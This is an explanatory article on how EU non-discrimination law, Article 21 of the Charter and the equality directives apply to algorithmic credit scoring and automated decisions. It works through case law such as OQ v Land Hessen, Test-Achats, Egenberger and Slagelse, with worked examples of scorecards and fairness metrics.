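# EU non-discrimination law and Article 21 of the Charter as a basis for regulating algorithmic decisions

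## EU law, credit scoring and automated decisions: the background

European Union non-discrimination law forbids employers, public bodies and many sellers of goods and services from treating people worse because of characteristics such as sex, ethnic origin or religion, known as protected grounds. Article 21 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union (the Charter) states the prohibition in general terms. Four directives from 2000 to 2006 (the equality directives) set out the details for particular grounds and areas of life.

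The directives date from a time when a person usually made the decision. Banks, employers and welfare offices now leave many decisions wholly or largely to software, which need not use artificial intelligence. *Legal protection against algorithmic discrimination in Europe* (Xenidis, 2025), a report for the Council of Europe (a human rights organisation separate from the EU), covers both systems that follow hand-written rules and systems that learn from data, because a fixed rule can also misclassify people.

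Credit scoring uses data to estimate how likely a person is to repay, and expresses the estimate as a number. The practice is old by the standards of the field. A low score can lead a lender to refuse someone a loan the same day.

### The layers of EU law

The treaties between the member states rank highest in EU law. They are primary law, as the European Commission's *Types of EU law* explains, and the EU can legislate only where they authorise it to. The Charter has been binding since 2009 and has the same rank as the treaties.

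The legislation that the EU institutions pass ranks below them and includes regulations and directives. A regulation, such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) or the AI Act, applies directly and uniformly in every member state, without a national statute to implement it. A directive binds the member states to a result but lets them choose how to achieve it. Each state must adopt national law to carry out the directive, which is called transposition, generally within two years. The Commission can bring proceedings against a state that fails to do so.

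EU equality law consists mostly of directives. Directive 2000/43 deals with race and ethnic origin, 2000/78 with employment, 2004/113 with sex in the supply of goods and services, and 2006/54 with sex in employment. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive also has its own non-discrimination rule. So a bank that uses one scoring model across the Union is subject to a single GDPR but 27 national versions of equality law, and a borrower who sues it for discrimination will normally rely on the national statute.

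The preliminary reference keeps the national versions from diverging. A national judge who is unsure what an EU rule means can pause the case and ask the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in Luxembourg. The CJEU interprets the rule and sends the case back to the national court, which decides who wins. Lower courts may ask, but a court of last instance must do so if it needs the answer to decide the case. The European Parliament's briefing *Preliminary reference procedure* adds that the state may be liable if such a court does not ask.

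A German dispute shows how the procedure works. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private credit information agency. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and for the deletion of entries she thought wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but withheld the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. In October 2018 she complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in June 2020. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating a score is already an automated decision under the GDPR when the lender "draws strongly" on that score. The CJEU ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that it is. The ruling came more than five years after her complaint, and the case still had to return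 to the Wiesbaden court.

EU institutions differ on how far a preliminary ruling binds other courts. According to a note to the CJEU's press release on the case, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), a ruling also binds other national courts that face a similar issue. According to the European Parliament briefing, it strictly binds only the courts in the same proceedings, and elsewhere has authority like that of a national supreme court's ruling. The difference is probably small for a credit agency in Lisbon or Warsaw, since few judges would ignore the ruling on either view.

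### How a lender builds a credit score

Lenders began to use statistics in the 1930s, though many still considered "character" the foundation of creditworthiness into the 1960s. Langenbucher (2023) notes in *Consumer Credit in The Age of AI* that politicians liked these methods because they seemed to replace personal prejudice with something objective. Machine learning has revived the hope that credit decisions can be made free of such prejudice.

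Lenders still widely use the scorecard, the classic credit-scoring product. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin, 2026) builds two scorecards from a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers. The developer first defines default, in this case as falling more than 90 days behind. The developer then takes past borrowers whose outcomes are known, cleans the data and picks input variables such as income, debts and earlier late payments. Next, the developer divides each variable into ranges and compares how often borrowers in each range defaulted. The default rate was 8.8 per cent among borrowers with a monthly income below about 2,700 and 4.4 per cent among those with 9,900 or more.

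A standard technique called logistic regression combines the variables. It multiplies each one by a weight and adds the results up to a total z, and the predicted chance of repayment is 1/(1 + e^−z). The fitting procedure chooses the weights that best match the past loans. Because the total is a sum, the developer can convert it into points that anyone can add up by hand. Part of one scorecard looks like this:

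| Monthly income | Points | Past payments 30–59 days late | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | 2 | None | 8 |
| Up to 3,000 | −4 | One | −13 |
| 3,000 to 5,000 | −3 | Two or more | −29 |
| 5,000 to 7,000 | 0 | | |
| 7,000 to 10,000 | 3 | | |
| Over 10,000 | 5 | | |

An applicant who earns 4,000 and has always paid on time gets 5 points for income and payment history. One who earns 12,000 and once paid a month late gets −8. On the scale Poretschkin uses, 20 points double the odds of repayment, so a single late payment, which lowers the score by 21 points, roughly halves them.

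People make choices at every stage of building a scorecard. An algorithm set the ranges in one version, and analysts set them by hand in the other. Both versions rank a randomly chosen good borrower above a randomly chosen defaulter about 85 per cent of the time. The developers also excluded age and number of dependents before they began, for ethical reasons. The model in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) uses the same dataset but starts with both variables included.

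A lender turns a credit score into a decision by setting a threshold. In the example in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026), the threshold is 10 per cent, so the lender accepts everyone whose predicted risk of serious delinquency is 10 per cent or less. A more cautious lender using the same model sets a lower threshold and refuses more people.

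Often one company calculates the score and another makes the decision. SCHUFA now publishes a score between 100 and 999 points, which is the sum of twelve criteria. Banks, telephone companies and online shops use this score. SCHUFA argued in the OQ case that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. But the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score is insufficient.

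### How a model can disadvantage a group

An algorithm can discriminate without anyone intending it to. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) describes a program that a British medical school wrote in the 1980s to sort applications, based on its own earlier admissions. The program disadvantaged women and people with an immigrant background, apparently because staff had done the same in the earlier decisions used as training data.

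Lenders face a less visible version of the problem because they learn how a loan turns out only if they grant it. Past data can therefore reveal which approvals were mistakes, but not which refusals were. In *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of credit scoring for small Malaysian businesses, researchers ran their model on applicants whom a consulting firm had earlier rejected. The model rated them all as medium or high risk, and the researchers took this as a sign that the firm had been appropriately conservative. This is weak evidence because a model fitted to approved applicants carries no information about how rejected ones would have repaid, a difficulty the study itself describes.

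The choice of what to predict can do harm even when the data are complete. Langenbucher imagines that lenders used to sell one ethnic group loans at predatory interest rates. Many of those borrowers defaulted because of the rate and would have repaid an ordinary loan. A model that predicts only "default" doesn't distinguish these defaults from others, so it gives lower scores to later applicants from the same group who ask for a loan on normal terms. Predicting default on a market-rate loan would give a different result, if the lender had the data.

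Proxies are variables that are not protected grounds but correlate with one. Zuiderveen Borgesius imagines a bank whose model, trained on twenty years of loans with no information about skin colour, links a certain postcode with default. If most people living there have the same ethnic origin, refusing applicants from that postcode disproportionately excludes people of that origin. Deleting the postcode may not help much, because other variables can carry the same information, and deleting all of those makes the predictions less accurate for everyone. The German statute at issue in the OQ case partly addressed this problem by not allowing scores calculated exclusively from address data.

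For years, the Dutch tax administration kept data on which childcare benefits applicants held a second nationality. According to Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, it used this data for automatic classification in its risk system, so no proxy for nationality was needed. IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros* reports that the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million and called the processing "unlawful, discriminatory and therefore improper". The government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal in early 2021, according to WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022). In the parliamentary questions *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) cite a judgment published on 25 November 2026 that holds the State liable for harm to an affected parent's children.

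### Bias and discrimination

Engineers and lawyers often mean different things by bias. To an engineer, it is a skew in a model's output that can be measured in several ways. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) groups the usual measures for credit scoring under three criteria. Independence requires that the model's results not depend on group membership, so that, for instance, the lender accepts men and women at the same rate. Separation requires equal error rates, so that among people who would repay, the lender refuses the same share of each group. Sufficiency requires that a given score indicate the same risk in every group.

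These criteria conflict when two groups default at different rates, because a model with imperfect predictions cannot produce scores that mean the same thing for both groups and also have the same error rates for both. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes how this conflict led to a dispute over COMPAS, an American system for predicting reoffending, in which journalists and the manufacturer each relied on a defensible measure of fairness.

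The choice of cut-off also affects disparities between groups. Suppose that half of group A has a predicted risk of 4 per cent and half has 12 per cent, while everyone in group B has 8 per cent. The average risk is the same in both groups. With a cut-off of 10 per cent, the lender accepts all of B and half of A. With a cut-off of 6 per cent, it accepts half of A and nobody from B. The disparity reverses even though the scores stay the same. An audit that looks only at acceptances therefore measures the combined effect of the model and the level of risk that one lender is willing to accept.

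Discrimination, unlike bias, is a legal finding that a court or another competent body makes about a particular treatment or practice. The claim has to involve a protected ground and an area of life that the law covers, and a measurement of bias cannot settle whether it does.

A credit model can be biased without discriminating in the legal sense. Langenbucher discusses a study of a German online shop in which customers with Android devices defaulted more often than customers with Apple devices. The gap was as large as that between customers with a median credit score and those at the 80th percentile. A model might well exaggerate this difference and overcharge Android users. But phone brand is not a protected ground, so however wrong the estimate, equality law gives those users no claim unless the brand is a proxy for a protected ground. Even a bias against a protected group may be lawful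 if it arises from a neutral practice that the lender can justify.

A credit score can also discriminate without being biased in the engineer's sense. A lender might find that sex helps to predict default, use it as an input and obtain scores that are equally accurate for men and women. Langenbucher is clear that, where the prohibition applies, a lender may not use an applicant's sex to infer credit risk, even if the inference is statistically sound. A more accurate model would still breach the prohibition if it used sex in this way.

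### The order of the legal questions

A lawyer whose client has been refused a loan first has to establish which law applies and whether it covers consumer loans. The applicable law may be the Charter, a national statute that transposes a directive, the GDPR, or more than one of these. The lawyer then needs a protected ground. The lists of grounds include ethnic origin and sex but not postcode, so a client refused because of their address has to connect it with a listed ground.

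The lawyer next has to determine whether the discrimination is direct or indirect. Direct discrimination is less favourable treatment on the ground itself, while indirect discrimination is a neutral practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without objective justification. Proof is hard to obtain when the lender or the agency holds the model and the client has only a letter of refusal. If the client can prove enough, the lawyer then has to consider whether the lender can justify its conduct by showing that it pursued a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

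The last question is where to take the case. A civil court, a data protection authority and an equality body (the national institution that promotes equal treatment and assists victims) have different powers and examine different issues. OQ went to a data protection commissioner about access to her data and its deletion, so the case before the courts concerned those issues, not equal treatment.

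## What Article 21 of the Charter prohibits and whom it binds

Article 21 of the Charter contains the widest prohibition of discrimination in EU law, so if OQ had complained of discrimination instead of asking for her data, her lawyer might have started there. But it is hard to use against a private company, because the Charter is addressed to public authorities and binds national ones only in certain situations.

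Article 21(1) prohibits discrimination based on "any ground such as" those it lists. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) reproduces the text with its official explanations in *Article 21*. The equality directives also name some of these grounds, namely sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. None of them names the others, which are colour, social origin, genetic features, language, political or other opinion, membership of a national minority, property and birth.

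The words "such as" leave the list of grounds open. This has had little effect so far, though it could help people whom a model scores lower because of their postcode or brand of phone. In a 2014 case that FRA lists under Article 21, a Danish childminder, Karsten Kaltoft, argued that his municipality had dismissed him for being obese. The CJEU found no general principle of EU law against obesity discrimination at work. It also declined to apply the Charter, because no EU employment rule covered obesity as such. Kaltoft could succeed only if his obesity amounted to a disability, which the employment directive does cover.

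Article 21(2) separately prohibits discrimination on grounds of nationality, but only within the scope of the EU treaties. According to the Charter's explanations, it corresponds to Article 18 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). In *Vatsouras and Koupatantze* (2009), the CJEU read the predecessor of Article 18 as a rule about how member states treat each other's citizens. If a Luxembourg authority disadvantages a Portuguese national because of their nationality, they can therefore invoke the prohibition, while a Moroccan national generally cannot.

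### Where the power to legislate comes from

Article 21 does not authorise the EU to pass anti-discrimination laws. The Charter's explanations state this explicitly and add that Article 21(1) does not lay down a "sweeping ban" on discrimination across public and private life. The explanations have no legal force of their own, but courts must take them into account. Under Article 51(2), the Charter as a whole gives the EU no new powers and does not widen the field in which EU law applies.

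Article 19 TFEU allows the Council, where the national governments are represented, to take action against discrimination on a closed list of six grounds, the same ones the equality directives cover. The Council must act unanimously and needs the consent of the European Parliament, so one government out of 27 can block a proposal. Three of the four equality directives are based on Article 19 or its predecessor. The fourth, Directive 2006/54 on sex equality in employment, is based on the treaty article about equal pay.

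The Charter's list of prohibited grounds includes language and property, but Article 19's list does not, so the EU cannot use Article 19 to forbid discrimination on those grounds, even if all 27 governments agree. It can sometimes forbid such discrimination through internal market laws, which do not need unanimity. One such law, the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, contains a non-discrimination rule that refers to Article 21.

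Article 19 also provides only that the Council "may" act, and the CJEU has accepted that the EU legislature decides when to do so in light of economic and social conditions. A person whom the directives don't protect can't use Article 21 to make the Council legislate.

### When a member state is bound

Under Article 51(1), the Charter always binds the EU's institutions and bodies, but it binds the member states "only when they are implementing Union law". According to the explanations in FRA's *Article 51*, member states here include regional and local authorities and other public organisations, so the Charter can bind a municipal welfare office as well as a ministry.

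The CJEU has read the word "implementing" fairly broadly. Its fact sheet *Field of Application of the Charter of Fundamental Rights* (2021) collects the cases. In *Åkerberg Fransson* (2013), Sweden prosecuted a man for tax fraud after the tax authority had already penalised him for the same false declarations. Part of the fraud concerned value added tax. EU law obliges member states to collect that tax and prevent evasion, so the CJEU held that the penalties and the prosecution implemented EU law and that the Charter applied.

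The Charter does not apply to a national measure merely because the EU could legislate in that area. In *Julián Hernández* (2014), the CJEU said a court should examine whether the national rule is intended to implement an EU provision, what kind of rule it is, whether it pursues aims other than those of EU law, and whether EU law has specific rules on the matter. If EU law imposes no specific obligation in the situation, the Charter does not apply.

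In two Spanish cases, the claimants needed a separate EU rule to apply before they could rely on the Charter, including Article 21. Mr Daouidi lost his job while off work after an accident, and the Spanish judge thought the injury was the real reason. The judge asked the CJEU whether the dismissal infringed Article 21(1), among other Charter rights. The CJEU answered in 2016 that being unable to work for an indeterminate time did not by itself make the limitation "long-term", as the employment directive's concept of disability requires, and concluded that it had no jurisdiction. In *UNESA* (2019), nuclear power companies complained that new taxes fell on them more heavily than on other electricity producers. The CJEU held that Article 21 could apply only if some other EU rule did, and that none of those cited governed the taxes.

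National rules that are more generous than EU law can also fall outside the Charter. In *TSN and AKT* (2019), Finnish collective agreements gave workers more than the four weeks of paid leave that an EU directive guarantees, and the CJEU held that the Charter did not govern the extra leave. By the same reasoning, if a member state extends its equality statute to a ground that no EU rule covers, Article 21 probably does not govern how it does so.

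The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows that one dispute can fall partly inside EU law and partly outside it. The rules on who receives the benefit are largely national, but the GDPR covered the tax administration's use of data on second nationality. An authority that applies the GDPR is implementing EU law, so the Charter can apply to the data processing even where it does not apply to the benefit rules.

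### Proportionate limits, and the problem of property

Article 52(1), which FRA reproduces in *Article 52*, allows limits on Charter rights if the law provides for them and they respect the essence of those rights. The limits must also be proportionate, meaning they are necessary and genuinely serve an objective of general interest or protect the rights of others.

This test suits a parliament or a police force better than a bank, as the ground of property shows. The French text of the Charter has *fortune* and the German *Vermögen*, so the word refers to wealth. A lender whose scoring model gives applicants points for savings treats them differently according to their wealth, and it could hardly assess credit without doing something similar. The justification is obvious, since people with savings are better able to repay. But a bank's scoring policy is not a limit that the law provides for,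 unless a statute requires or permits it. A court that applied Article 21 directly to lenders would have to adapt Article 52(1) or find another way to let banks consider an applicant's means.

The directives have their own tests for justification, and it isn't always clear how these relate to Article 52(1). *Impact of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights on Antidiscrimination Law* warns that the case law on this point could become incoherent and notes that many discrimination judgments do not cite Article 21.

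### Striking down EU law: Test-Achats

Article 21 most directly affects the EU's own legislation. The leading example concerns insurance, where companies had long used customers' sex to predict how long they would live or how often they would crash their cars.

Directive 2004/113 in principle prohibited insurers from using sex to set different premiums or benefits in new contracts concluded after 21 December 2007. But Article 5(2) let member states decide before that date to permit proportionate differences where sex was a determining factor in the risk, provided that accurate data supported this and were published and kept up to date. Belgium used the option for life insurance. The consumer organisation Test-Achats and two individuals challenged the Belgian statute before the country's Constitutional Court, which asked the CJEU whether Article 5(2) was valid.

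The Council defended the exception by arguing that men and women were not in comparable situations, because insurers sort customers by statistical risk and the risks may differ between the sexes. In *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats* (2011), the CJEU replied that comparability depends on the purpose of the measure. The directive's purpose was unisex pricing, with the opt-out framed as an exception to that rule, so men and women were comparable for its purposes. The legislature could introduce equality gradually, with transitional periods, but it had set no end date for the exception, so the unequal treatment could continue indefinitely. The CJEU held that this was incompatible with Article 21 and with Article 23, on equality between women and men, and declared Article 5(2) of the directive invalid from 21 December 2012.

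The exemption required sound statistics, but the CJEU still struck it down because it was permanent and worked against the directive's own aim. The court did not hold that statistics can never justify unequal treatment.

Advocate General Juliane Kokott had wanted to go further. An advocate general gives the CJEU a reasoned, non-binding opinion before the judges decide. In the opinion *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others* (2010), Kokott argued that insurers used sex as a "substitute criterion" for things that were harder to measure. Life expectancy depends heavily on a person's work, diet, drug use and social circumstances, and none of these follows reliably from sex, which is merely easier to record. Kokott thought that neither convenience nor the prospect of higher premiums for some customers could justify direct discrimination. The opinion compares the practice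 to charging people more for health insurance because their skin colour affects their risk of skin cancer, which Kokott thought nobody would accept.

This argument matters more to the designer of a credit model than the judgment does, because such models routinely use easily observed characteristics to estimate ones that are harder to observe. It does not apply equally to every ground. Kokott distinguished sex from age, which changes naturally over a lifetime, so even under this argument a lender that uses age may be in a better legal position than one that uses sex.

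The opinion also concedes that the Council could, in principle, have left insurance out of the directive, as long as the choice was not arbitrary. If it had, there would have been no exemption to strike down, and the directive would not have stopped Belgian insurers from continuing to price by sex.

### Disputes between private parties

A directive binds member states, so a claimant cannot normally rely on it alone against a private employer or bank. If a state has transposed a directive badly, someone treated unfairly by a company may have no claim against that company under the directive. The CJEU has partly closed this gap by letting claimants rely on the fundamental right behind the directive.

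The case law began with a German statute that allowed employers to hire workers aged 52 or over on fixed-term contracts without giving a reason for the time limit. Werner Mangold, who was 56, challenged such a contract. In *Mangold* (2005), the CJEU held that non-discrimination on grounds of age was a general principle of EU law and that German judges had to set aside any national provision that conflicted with it. The decision was controversial, partly because Germany's deadline for transposing the employment directive had not yet passed.

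*Kücükdeveci* (2010) gave the rule a firmer legal basis. Ms Kücükdeveci had worked for Swedex for ten years, since the age of 18. When Swedex dismissed her, it calculated her notice period as if she had worked there for three years, because German law ignored employment before the age of 25. This time the deadline for transposing the directive had passed, and Gasteen explains in an account of the ruling that this brought the German law within the scope of EU law. The operative part of the judgment, reproduced on FRA's *CJEU* page, makes national courts responsible for upholding the principle in proceedings between individuals. In training slides on EU equality law, Muir describes the rule as taking its substance from the directive and its legal force from the constitutional right.

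In *Vera Egenberger v Evangelisches Werk für Diakonie und Entwicklung* (2018), the CJEU applied this approach to Article 21 itself. Vera Egenberger, who belongs to no denomination, applied for a job with a social-action agency of the Protestant Church in Germany. EU Law Radar's *Case C-414/16, Egenberger* notes that the job was to write a report on Germany's compliance with the UN convention against racial discrimination. The advertisement required applicants to be church members. The CJEU held that the ban on religious discrimination in Article 21(1) is sufficient in itself to give people a right they can use against each other in a field that EU law covers.

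*Cresco* (2019) shows that this can be costly even for an employer that followed national law. Austria made Good Friday a paid holiday only for members of four churches. Markus Achatzi, who worked for a private detective agency and belonged to none of those churches, claimed the extra pay for working that day. The CJEU found direct discrimination on grounds of religion. Until Austria changed its statute, private employers had to give other employees the same entitlement.

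Not every Charter right binds private parties in this way. Rossi (2019), a judge at the CJEU, contrasts these rulings with *AMS* (2014), on workers' right to information and consultation. The CJEU refused to let workers use that right on its own against a private employer because it depends on conditions in national law. To be used in this way, a right has to be mandatory and also unconditional, meaning that it needs no further legislation to give it content. Article 51(1) mentions only EU bodies and member states, but in *Bauer* (2018), on paid leave, the CJEU held that it does not address whether private parties can be bound, and so does not rule it out. *Fundamental Rights and the Horizontal Enforcement of the EU Labour Legislation* (Costamagna and Grossio, 2026) still treats "mandatory" and "unconditional" as the two requirements.

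The leading cases concern age and religion. The same reasoning should hold for sex and ethnic origin, which Article 21 also lists, but this is much less certain for grounds the article does not name. In *K.L. v X* (2024), a Polish worker on a fixed-term contract was dismissed without being given reasons, which Polish law required only for permanent staff. The Polish court pointed out that earlier cases such as *Cresco* had involved listed grounds, and asked whether Article 21 could also help a fixed-term worker against a private employer. The CJEU reformulated the questions and decided the case under Article 47, the right to an effective remedy. Phone brand and postcode are even less similar to the listed grounds than fixed-term employment is.

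National courts do not always follow the CJEU's rulings. In *Dansk Industri* (2016), the CJEU told the Danish Supreme Court that the principle against age discrimination prevailed over a Danish statute, even in a dispute between private persons. In its judgment, which the Courts of Denmark have published in English, the Supreme Court accurately restated the rule from *Mangold* and *Kücükdeveci*. It then refused to apply the rule because it found no basis in Denmark's law on accession to the EU for letting an unwritten principle override a clear statute.

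### Automated assessment by the state: air passenger data

*Ligue des droits humains* (2022) shows what Article 21 can do when a public authority runs the system. Under the EU's Passenger Name Record Directive, airlines send booking data to a national passenger information unit. Software compares the data with police databases and preset criteria to identify people whom officers should examine more closely for links to terrorism or serious crime. A Belgian human rights organisation challenged the statute that transposed the directive into national law. The Charter clearly applied because Belgium was implementing EU law.

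In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the CJEU examined the system under Article 21 and the rights to private life and data protection. It upheld the directive, but only by reading it narrowly. The digital rights network EDRi regretted the outcome in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* (2022). According to a summary that IEU Monitoring reposted, the units may compare passengers only with databases of persons or objects sought or under alert, and these databases must be non-discriminatory. The criteria must not use protected characteristics. Even neutrally worded criteria must not put people with those characteristics at a particular disadvantage, so the judgment also covers proxies. An officer must review each match individually before the authorities act on it.

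The CJEU also barred the units from using machine learning that can change the assessment process without human intervention or review. This ban is not a general rule about AI, because it depends on the directive's requirement that the criteria be "pre-determined". Banks face no such requirement when they choose a model. A model that developers train once, check and then leave unchanged arguably falls outside this ban, although it may have learned just as much bias from its training data. The judgment doesn't specify how to determine whether a database is discriminatory.

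### Could Article 21 alone govern a private lender's model?

A private bank's model might give lower scores to people who apply in a foreign language. Those applicants may not be able to sue the bank under Article 21 alone, even though language is a listed ground and *Egenberger* allows claims between private parties.

*Egenberger* applies only in a field that EU law covers, and the applicant cannot use Article 21 itself to show that EU law covers lending. That argument would be circular, and *UNESA* and *Daouidi* rule it out. The employment directive provided the link to EU law in *Kücükdeveci*, *Egenberger* and *Cresco*, but no equality directive covers language discrimination in lending. The applicant might recast the claim as one about ethnic origin, which a directive does cover, but would then have to show a disadvantage to an ethnic group.

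The GDPR might provide the link instead. It clearly applies to credit scoring, and under the ruling in OQ's case the score itself can be an automated decision. On a broad view, EU law then governs everything the bank does with the applicant's data, so Article 21 applies to all of it. On a narrow view, the GDPR regulates how the bank handles data but not who should get a loan, so EU law does not govern the refusal. *TSN and AKT* supports the narrow view, because the CJEU asked there whether EU law governed the particular aspect in dispute. The broad view is stronger when the applicant challenges the scoring rather than the refusal, but neither view seems safe enough to build a case on.

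A woman who claims sex discrimination is in almost the opposite position. Directive 2004/113 covers services, so the link to EU law exists, but she will normally sue under the national statute that transposes the directive and may never need the Charter. Article 21 helps her if that statute is defective. For example, if the statute exempts banks and the directive does not, she can rely on Article 21 to ask the judge to set the exemption aside.

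Even where Article 21 applies, it contains no definition of indirect discrimination, no rule on who must prove what, and no sanction. Kokott argued in *Test-Achats* that the ban on sex discrimination needs no legislation to spell it out. That argument is persuasive when an insurer openly charges men and women different prices, but less so for a model with hundreds of inputs, where the parties disagree about whether there was unequal treatment at all. A judge relying only on Article 21 would have to borrow the tests from the directives.

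The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive is a better legal route than the GDPR for the applicant who wrote in a foreign language, because its non-discrimination rule concerns the granting of credit itself.

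## Which grounds and which areas of life the equality directives cover

Article 21 helps a claimant only where another EU rule already applies, which makes the coverage of the four equality directives important. Each directive lists the grounds it protects and the areas of life it covers (its material scope), and a claim must fall within both lists. The table shows which directive, if any, covers each combination of ground and area.

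| Protected ground | Employment | Social protection | Education | Goods and services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racial or ethnic origin | 2000/43 | 2000/43 | 2000/43 | 2000/43 |
| Sex | 2006/54 | 2006/54, workplace schemes only | None | 2004/113 |
| Religion or belief | 2000/78 | None | None | None |
| Disability | 2000/78 | None | None | None |
| Age | 2000/78 | None | None | None |
| Sexual orientation | 2000/78 | None | None | None |

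Employment here includes vocational training, social protection includes healthcare, and goods and services include housing. The older Directive 79/7 covers sex discrimination in state social security.

Outside employment, the four directives protect people against discrimination on grounds of ethnic origin and, in part, sex, but not age, disability, religion or sexual orientation. If a bank's hiring software marks down a 58-year-old because of her age, she can rely on the national law that transposes Directive 2000/78. No equality directive covers her if the bank's lending software marks down her loan application for the same reason.

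The protection is broad within employment. *TP* (2023) concerned a freelance editor who lost his work for Polish public television because of his sexual orientation. The CJEU held that Directive 2000/78 protects people who work, whatever the legal form of their contract, and that freedom of contract did not entitle the broadcaster to refuse to contract with him. The directive does not cover lending, so a bank that refused him a loan for the same reason would not breach it.

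The table shows only the minimum the directives require. Member states can adopt stricter rules, and many have extended their statutes to more grounds and areas of life (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020, *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law*).

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) confirms that both directives from 2000 apply to discrimination by AI systems, but only within their existing scope. Neither covers migration control or law enforcement. If a welfare office's model flags people for fraud checks because of their ethnic origin, Directive 2000/43 applies. If the model flags people because they are disabled, Directive 2000/78 does not apply, because it doesn't cover welfare.

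### What counts as ethnic origin

Ethnic origin is the only ground the directives cover in every area listed in the table, so claimants have good reason to frame their case as ethnic discrimination. Directive 2000/43 does not define ethnic origin, and it excludes differences of treatment based on nationality.

The CJEU clarified what counts as ethnic origin in *Slagelse* (2025), a case about Danish public housing. The Danish legislation used the category "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants", which officials determined from the nationality and country of birth of people and their parents. The CJEU held that ethnic origin depends on several factors, including shared nationality, religion, language, culture and traditions. Nationality or country of birth alone is not enough, but either can count alongside other factors. The court also held that a category can be based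 on ethnic origin even if it includes many ethnic groups. Otherwise the directive would not protect people from rules that disadvantage several groups at once.

This helps the applicant whose bank gives lower scores to people who write in a foreign language, because she does not have to show that the bank disadvantaged one particular ethnic group. She probably still needs evidence of more than language, because the CJEU requires a combination of factors. The Dutch parents whose second nationality went into the tax administration's risk system would face a similar difficulty if nationality were their only evidence.

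### Is lending a service "available to the public"?

The directives on ethnic origin and sex apply to a loan only if lending is a service available to the public. Langenbucher writes that credit underwriting "is not usually understood as a publicly available service". On this view, each member state's private law long governed discrimination by lenders.

Directive 2004/113 gives the doubt some support because it covers goods and services available to the public "irrespective of the person concerned". A lender looks at the applicant before deciding, unlike a baker, who sells bread to anyone who pays. German law limits some civil-law claims on similar reasoning.

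After *Slagelse*, it is hard to deny that lending is a service. The CJEU held that a service must be an economic activity, and that an activity is economic if the provider does not supply it for free. It did not matter that the landlords were non-profit organisations or charged less than the market rent. A loan at interest easily meets this test.

It is less clear whether lending is available to the public, but housing and insurance are useful comparisons. Landlords often check a tenant's income and references, yet Directive 2000/43 expressly includes housing. Insurers assess each customer's risk much as lenders do, yet Directive 2004/113 has a specific rule on "insurance and related financial services", which was at issue in *Test-Achats*. If individual assessment were enough to take a service outside the directives, those provisions would make little sense, and any business could avoid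 the directives by vetting its customers.

The requirement excludes some situations. The European Commission thinks that many evictions from unlawfully occupied housing fall outside Directive 2000/43, because nobody had offered that housing to the public. A bank that advertises loans and invites anyone to apply online, however, does offer them to the public. Automated scoring makes the bank even more like the baker, because the bank puts every applicant through the same procedure and no manager judges their character.

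The arguments for including consumer loans are therefore stronger. But *Slagelse* concerned housing, and a lender can still argue that credit is not covered, which makes a claim slower and more expensive. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive avoids this dispute for the loans it covers.

The equality directives apply less clearly to credit agencies than to banks. SCHUFA sells scores to lenders, so it could argue that it supplies no service to the people it scores. The ruling in OQ's case treats a score as a decision under the GDPR, but it doesn't settle who supplies a service under the directives.

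### Closed lists of grounds

The lists of grounds in the equality directives are closed, unlike the one in Article 21. In *Chacón Navas* (2006), a catering company in Spain had dismissed Sonia Chacón Navas while she was on long-term sick leave. The CJEU held that sickness is not the same as disability and that courts cannot add it to the grounds in Directive 2000/78 by analogy. For the same reason, Kaltoft, the Danish childminder, could not rely on obesity as a separate ground. In *Zetschek* (2024), the CJEU confirmed that the list in Directive 2000/78 is exhaustive and does not cover differences between professional categories.

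The CJEU has also interpreted some of the listed grounds narrowly. It held in *S.C.R.L.* (2022) that "religion or belief" does not include political or trade union beliefs, or artistic, sporting and aesthetic preferences. Langenbucher mentions party affiliation, taste in music and daily workout time among the data that can help predict loan default, where privacy law allows lenders to use them. If an employer put the same data into a hiring model, a rejected candidate could not claim that her politics or taste in music was a protected belief. She would have to show that the data were a proxy for a listed ground, as taste in music might be for ethnic origin.

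Discrimination can also be hard to challenge when it arises from a combination of grounds. David Parris, a lecturer at Trinity College Dublin, wanted his partner to receive a survivor's pension. The pension scheme required couples to have married or entered a civil partnership before the employee turned 60, but Irish law did not let same-sex couples do either until after Parris had reached that age. In *Parris* (2016), the CJEU found no discrimination on grounds of sexual orientation or age taken separately, and held that the two together could not form a new category of discrimination.

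A model can easily produce this kind of result. Suppose that hiring software accepts 60 per cent of younger women and older men, but only 40 per cent of older women and younger men. If the four groups are the same size, the software accepts half of the candidates of each sex and half of those in each age group. An older woman who looks at sex or age alone finds no disparity. To show one, she would have to persuade the court to compare her only with older men. The Pay Transparency Directive of 2023 recognises discrimination on a combination of sex and other grounds, but it deals only with pay.

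### Groups that models create

A legislature that writes a closed list of protected grounds has to know in advance which groups need protection, but models sort people into groups that no legislature has considered. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2022), in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*, give the example of Dutch car insurers that charged drivers more if their flat number included a letter, such as 4A or 20C. They also imagine an online shop that charges users of a certain web browser more because it has found that they pay less attention to prices.

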